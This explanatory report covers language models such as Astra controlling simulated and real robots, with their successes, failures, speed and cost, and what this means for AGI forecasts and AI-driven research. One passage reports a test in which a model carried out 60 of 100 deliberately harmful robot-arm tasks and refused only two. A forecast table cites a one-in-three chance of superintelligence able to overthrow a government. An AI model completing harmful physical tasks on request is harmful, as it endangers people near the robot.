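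Extra steps helped because Astra could often notice a failed grasp and change its approach, but they didn't help when it misjudged what had gone wrong. In one task it had to hang a mug on a peg. Its head camera showed the handle overlapping the peg, so it took the mug to be hanging, but the peg wasn't through the handle and the mug ended up on the table. Models made the same kind of depth error with the falling Wal-Mart letter. Extra steps also couldn't undo a spill. When a cup tipped over and spilled on the table, Astra stood it up and went on pouring.

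### Why the plug never went in

The same researchers then tried Astra on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. It moved solid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one arm, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots.

Part of the difference between the results in simulation and on real robots comes from comparing different tasks. The LIBERO benchmarks mostly involve moving solid objects, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and Astra was nearly as good at that on real robots. The software for the two LIBERO benchmarks in the table also gave Astra the objects' positions, which a camera can only estimate. Precise work was difficult in simulation too, until Astra had many more steps.

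A real robot can't take those extra steps so freely. In simulation, an arm that misses the socket with a plug can back away and try again as often as the limit allows, but a real plug that misses presses against the wall or the socket. On one arm, two of the three plug trials ended when a collision triggered a joint fault that Astra couldn't clear. Astra also couldn't directly measure the load its commands put on the robot. On another robot, a finger joint reached 62 °C during repeated grasps and had to stop.

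Astra had no demonstrations on the real robots either, only instructions written by people. These instructions could make a large difference. With one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy, then succeeded in all three after someone wrote scripts for the grasps. So a person supplied much of the skill that Astra could extract from recordings in the simulated tests.

Astra might still be able to insert a plug occasionally, despite failing all 11 times. If its true success rate were 20% and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 11 about 9% of the time (0.8^11). But the failures do rule out a success rate close to its scores in simulation. The plug trials also predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at such work, since it got a perfect score in simulation at fitting parts onto the conveyor cart.

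Astra was better than expected at getting a useful view. When it tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth, and the flower fell beside the vase. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera pointed at the opening, then inserted the flower. A dedicated model would be unlikely to learn this from demonstrations, because the person controlling the robot usually watches the scene directly and has no reason to move a camera.

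### A simulated home with a running clock

Most simulators pause while a model computes. On RoboDojo, the usual step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Cai and colleagues therefore built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing. They gave Astra everyday requests, such as making breakfast, without any demonstrations.

Astra watched an egg frying and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But deciding took 8 seconds, and the burner stayed on until about 90 seconds after the egg was done. By then the egg had charred. In another run, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then went to carry fruit to the table and left the door open for almost 8 minutes. It also kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn, while the sink filled and overflowed.

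Astra failed the breakfast task for a different reason. It had planned where its gripper should go but not where to stand, something people learn about their own bodies without being taught. It held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. These are a few selected episodes, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But a test that checked only the final state would have missed some of the failures, since the refrigerator, for example, was closed by the end.

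### Speed, cost and safety

Dedicated robots are several times slower than people, and robots controlled by Astra can be much slower still. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and one attempt to pick something up and drop it took over an hour. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports an average of 18.56 seconds per decision in one test. It also describes a BMW production line that needs a part loaded every 37 seconds, so Astra would have time for about two decisions per part. Astra took four hours to put a pen in a holder, at a cost of $55.

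Walking requires even faster reactions. 机器之心 reports that a four-legged robot lasted five seconds when Astra controlled it directly, sending 50 commands a second. The solution, as in Figure's Helix, is to leave the fast adjustments to a separate controller. With this arrangement, Astra told the real humanoid where to walk and succeeded in all three trials.

Dedicated models are cheaper. Dream-1, released in October 2026, predicts how a scene will change and the movements that would change it. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says that Dream-1 can control two-armed robots it has never been trained on, at prices starting from $3 an hour. The best language model costs about $230 an hour, based on its RoboDojo-RC figures. But the company picked many of the clips on its page, so they don't show how often Dream-1 succeeds. A robot with a lower hourly price may still cost more per finished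 task if it fails most of the time.

Running such a large model on the robot itself is also impractical. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought that one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. For now, the results with π0.5 favour using a language model to check a faster model.

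Better control also makes misuse easier. In RoboHarm, a September test cited by Cai and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful trials with a robot arm and refused only two. An earlier model might have failed most of these trials because it controlled the arm poorly.

### What caused the jump

One possible cause is better coding, since these models control robots partly by writing programs. Another is spatial reasoning. When OpenAI launched Astra, it showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made, including a car's transmission, and Williams says these led people to try it on robots. A third is training on robot data. *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？* (胡, 2026) quotes Wang Qian, who runs a Chinese robot company, as saying that OpenAI bought a lot of robot data and trained Astra on some of it. Wang offered no documents. He competes with OpenAI, and the claim suits his company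 because its business depends on such data.

Playground tried to separate these causes with its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its odds of getting the higher score on a benchmark are:

odds = 10^(*d*/400)

A lead of 120 points therefore means odds of about 2 to 1 of outscoring the other model. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051, about 800 points above π0, which was the best robot model in the index in October 2024. That gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0. This doesn't mean that it completes 100 times as many tasks, because a model that always won by a small margin could have equally high odds.

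Playground compared the robot-control ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks. Models that scored higher on coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Playground then fitted a line to the 13 models released before October and used it to predict the newer models' ratings from their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points above its prediction, or nine times the expected odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points above. When the prediction also accounted for a general measure of intelligence, the gaps were still 362 and 186 points.

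This is good evidence that coding alone didn't produce the November gains. Gemini 4 Carbon's coding results are almost as good as GPT-6.2 Astra's, yet it is close to the line. This suggests that the relationship doesn't simply get steeper near the top, which would otherwise be plausible with so few models. Carbon had also matched people at drawing floor plans from photographs, which makes spatial reasoning a less convincing explanation. However, drawing floor plans requires little of the judgement needed to close a gripper around a mug, and Playground didn't measure spatial skill.

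Playground believes that the leading companies have been fine-tuning their models for robots, though it admits that public results can't identify the cause. It sells evaluations to companies that build robot models, so it benefits if the field seems to be moving fast, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour one cause over another. Robot training seems the most likely explanation for November. 数智前线 reports that OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet for robotics in March and greatly increased its robotics hiring in September. If robot training is the cause, the newest models are less general than they look, and their success is weaker evidence about whether skill learned from text and pictures carries over to movement.

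September's jump is easier to explain. Playground used models from that time to draw its line, and GPT-6 Astra cannot have been nearly as far above that line as its successor was. A modest improvement can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 70% of the time, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it finishes about 35%.

### Projecting a year ahead

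According to Playground, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks after the start of September. If the faster pace continued for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace, it would complete about a quarter.

If an attempt still costs $11.50 and nine in ten succeed, each success costs about $13, close to Playground's figure. The projection doesn't rely on cheaper or faster models. Its cost estimate could be too pessimistic, since token prices may well fall.

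The success rate is much less certain, because the five-week doubling time reflects one large step more than a steady rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 317 points above GPT-6 Astra's, and 281 of those points came from two releases within eight days in November. In the roughly nine weeks between GPT-6 Astra's release and the beginning of November, the leading rating rose by only 36 points, less than a third of a doubling. That pace implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is slower than the two-year trend.

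Ember-0 gives some independent support for rapid progress. Between two models released eleven weeks apart, the share of tasks completed rose from 19.6% to 41.2%. This multiplies the odds of completing a task by 2.9, which means the odds doubled about every seven weeks. But this compares only two models, and the second accounts for much of the rise in Playground's index.

Averages can also rise while robots still fail particular tasks, as happened with the laundry in the humanoid test. The strongest evidence against a lasting barrier comes from precision tasks. Playground measured no progress on them in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold in three months. If companies have only recently begun training their general models for robots, more large improvements are likely, and an estimate of a quarter of the hardest tasks by November 2027 looks too low. Reaching nine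 in ten would take several more improvements like November's, including on tasks where a robot can't safely try again.

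## What the gaps imply for timelines to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. A robot's failure to insert a plug delays AGI only under definitions that include physical tasks. Two people who agree about everything machines could do in December 2026 can therefore still predict dates for AGI that are decades apart.

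### What AGI has to match

The broadest definitions cover all paid work, including physical work such as plumbing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave this an even chance of happening within 45 years. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their average for an even chance was 122 years. But machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the 77-year difference must come mostly from the wording.

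In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, leaving out movement and touch because they wanted to measure mental ability, not physical ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. A high total can hide a gap like that, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember the previous day's work.

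Other definitions are based on job performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

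Chollet's standard doesn't require hands either. It measures how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, but a company could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition with a very inefficient learner by training it on millions of examples from every office job. A system that learned as fast as a person could meet Chollet's standard and still know too little to do most jobs. Poor sample efficiency therefore rules out AGI by Chollet's definition, while under the other definitions developers may be able to overcome it with enough data and money.

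Leaving out hands seems right for a definition of intelligence, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent, but not for one meant to show when machines could replace human labour. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, and that those tasks make up 34% of working hours. That would put all physical tasks at about 45% of working hours.

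### Waiting for the slowest ability

If AGI requires every human ability, it can't arrive until machines match the last one. For example, if seeing, using language, learning from one example and working with hands each had an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030, and the four were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be 41% (0.8^4). Leaving working with hands out of the definition would raise it to 51%.

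The four abilities probably aren't independent, though. A more efficient way to learn could improve them all at once, and if they arrived together or not at all, the chance of having all four would stay at 80%. So the weakest-link argument is sound by definition, but it implies a late date only if the abilities advance separately.

A missing ability can also limit what the others achieve. If a share *h* of a task's time needs hands, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by:

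speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

A ten-hour laboratory task might consist of three hours at the bench and seven hours of planning and analysis. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, the task takes 3.7 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. Even if that work became instantaneous, the task would still take three hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 10/3, or about 3.3. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

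Handing the bench work to a robot may not help. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, so the three hours would become 9 to 30. But the robot can work at night, and the laboratory can buy several.

The engineer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, thinks that people who expect AI to transform the world quickly overlook the practical limits on making things. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he points out that a chip takes three months to make and that the cheap boat from China takes three weeks, which more intelligence wouldn't shorten. Suppliers also send the wrong part, and parts fail for no obvious reason.

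But the share of time that needs manual work isn't fixed. A better analyst might need fewer experiments, and if the bench work fell from three hours to one, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 10. Some problems can be solved without any manual work, as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem showed. The calculation is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone could transform manufacturing in a few months, but a much weaker one to forecasts about mathematics, software or law.

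### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2025 that models' inability to improve with practice mattered more for office work than their lack of hands. Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to use language models for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. The human editors had started out less capable in some ways but kept noticing small things and improving, while a model could only be given longer instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing the next pupil a set of notes.

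Models did learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

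Patel (2025) gave another reason for doubt in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He observed that AI companies were training many separate skills into their models in advance. If they were close to a system that learned as people do, most of that effort would be pointless, since the system could learn each skill on the job. This is suggestive, but a company close to such a system might still train skills in advance because it has products to sell in the meantime.

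In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference was one of degree. He said people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Machines were worse at judging their own work and at learning from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also thought most useful tasks had a different bottleneck. In software, for example, models couldn't yet match a programmer given three hours, mainly because the models were confused or bad at long tasks.

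That last point has held up well. By May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours 80% of the time. But nobody had found a dependable way to make a model keep learning, and methods for writing new facts into a network's weights still erase many of the old ones. Patel was right about this gap but seems to have overestimated how much it would hold models back.

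Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 13, when he wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel had changed his view of how soon people or AI would enable models to learn on the job, but he still didn't think they could do it. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but still couldn't be his video editor.

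### AI that improves AI

Patel now argues that AI should master AI research much as it mastered mathematics, because the research happens on computers and often has measurable results. Large numbers of automated researchers would then find better ways to train AI, including ways to learn from fewer examples, without needing robots. Patel expects them to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

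The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask profound questions. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know which training recipe works and can find out by trying many.

AI was speeding up research by late 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their daily spending on them from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer, though that measures spending rather than results.

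If Claude leads 26% of the work and that share of the time dropped to zero, the same bottleneck formula shows that research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The doubling that METR found therefore suggests that AI also speeds up the work people lead. Research could go ten times as fast only if the work AI can't accelerate took up less than a tenth of the time.

Computing power is the most likely obstacle. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, why extreme superintelligence was unlikely within a few years. Erdil replied that AI would have to keep finding much better uses for a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data before the gains ran out. He thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify high confidence. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, gave slightly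 better than even odds that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Such disagreement isn't new, and METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR set up because people drew such different conclusions from the same measurements.

Another objection, from Cindy Wu on the social network X, is that somebody must first define what to improve, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat on. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game measure supports Wu's point more than Patel's. GPT-6 Astra had already learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer actions than people typically need, but GPT-6 still couldn't do the editor's job. The games are short and have clear goals, while an editor spends months working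 out what an audience likes. A machine can evidently score very well on a measure of fast learning without becoming the kind of learner Patel wants.

If automated research found a learning method as sample-efficient as humans, the effect could be sudden. Greenblatt put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon. At the brain's efficiency, one such run would provide more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people, so poor sample efficiency needn't prevent automated research from starting.

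The argument is weaker for robot hands. Better algorithms could let a robot learn from fewer demonstrations, and one reason to expect this is that general models began to control robots well in September. But better algorithms can't immediately produce millions of robots or cheaper motors, and they can't speed up the physical test of a grip on a real jar. If AI research is automated in the next few years, an AGI limited to cognitive work could arrive well before one that also does physical work.

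### Reading dates off a trend

Some forecasters extrapolate from a trend instead of asking which gaps remain. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), puts the horizon's doubling time at about seven months. If the trend continues, models would complete a full day's intellectual work at 50% success in early 2027.

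The same method works for a higher success rate. Mythos had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach an eight-hour day after about 1.4 doublings, around March 2027, and a working month of 170 hours after 5.8 doublings, around September 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the eight-hour mark by 2030, years later than this trend implies.

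Trend lines predicted FrontierMath scores better than judgement did, at least when drawn with odds instead of percentages. The best score rose from 2% to about 40% during 2025, so the odds of solving a problem went from 1 to 49 to about 2 to 3, a 33-fold increase. Another nine months at that rate would multiply the odds by 14 and bring the score to about 90%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. He admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

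It's easy to find a trend line that fits once the results are in. A line through robots' results on precision tasks up to August 2026 would have been flat and would have missed the jump that followed. Forecasters who extrapolate must also decide which point on the line counts as AGI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, explains that its original model used METR's trend to date an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. That is a sensible use of data on software tasks. Extending the forecast to every office job requires the research-automation argument, or something like it, because the trend doesn't measure work that takes months to learn and has no clear test of success.

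### What forecasters expect

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events). It asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave general intelligence an 80% chance of happening, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median in the late 2050s, though this calculation is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

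Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes a summary of the far more alarming views of Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* (2026) reports a survey of 61 specialists at the technology company SoftServe on when robots will become part of everyday life.

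| Who, and when in 2026 | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, excluding physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Ege Erdil, November | "Full automation" | Median 2040 |
| Ege Erdil, November | An intelligence explosion gives AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
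| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | The same | Over 50% |
| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Projection from robot prices, September | Robots are cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks | 40 years |
| SoftServe specialists, October | Robots are an ordinary part of daily life | 85% say at least 5–10 years |

Erdil's two answers are compatible because he expects ordinary progress to let machines take over most or all work within a couple of decades, even if AI doesn't improve itself explosively by 2029. His date for full automation is ten years earlier than the panel's median for AGI, even though full automation sounds harder to achieve. The comparison is loose because the summary of the debate doesn't define "full automation".

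The robot projection is based on cost, not ability. Anthropic found that robots were cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and calculated that the share would take forty years to reach 10% if prices kept falling as they had in the past. Mass production of humanoids could break that trend, as could software that lets a buyer spread the price of one cheap arm over many jobs. The figure is therefore better read as a warning about how expensive robots are than as a prediction. In Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, the head of Neura Robotics says this will happen within two to five years. He sells robots, and doing it in two years would require factories that nobody has built.

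Forecasters tend to revise their dates in the same direction at the same time, which makes their agreement less reassuring. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked individual forecasters and found that they mostly brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, and pushed them back in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 brought it forward again. If forecasters weighed all the evidence properly, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next change, so long runs in one direction suggest that they react to the latest models.

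### How long hard things stayed hard

Todd's review makes it possible to check what happened to tasks that forecasters thought would stay hard. On four tests of ability, most of them expected too little:

| Test | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
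| METR's time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last miss is the most striking because the researchers were off by 28 years on a question about their own field. Others were closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Todd, who had been arguing since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

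Some forecasts were still too optimistic. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, AI automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd judges that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

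So on these tests, a task's current difficulty was a poor guide to how long it would stay hard. The same was true of ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose from below 1% to 100% within nine months. But these tests aren't a random sample of hard tasks. All of them are digital, each has a fairly clear measure of success, and AI companies were working hard on that kind of problem. None of them tests whether a machine can learn a job over six months or do up a button. They are good evidence that a model's weakness at, say, inferring what a photograph implies could disappear within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence about how soon a machine could do the video editor's job, and provide very little evidence about the plumber's.

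The best record of forecasts about physical work is the 2016 survey. Its researchers gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in under ten years, but expected them to need more than 40 to prove theorems fit for leading journals. The theorems came first. AI was proving them by 2026, when robots could fold many clothes but much more slowly than people. The survey's error was much larger for theorems, which arrived more than 30 years earlier than forecast. In the November debate, Erdil predicted that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, which would be only a few years later than the survey forecast.
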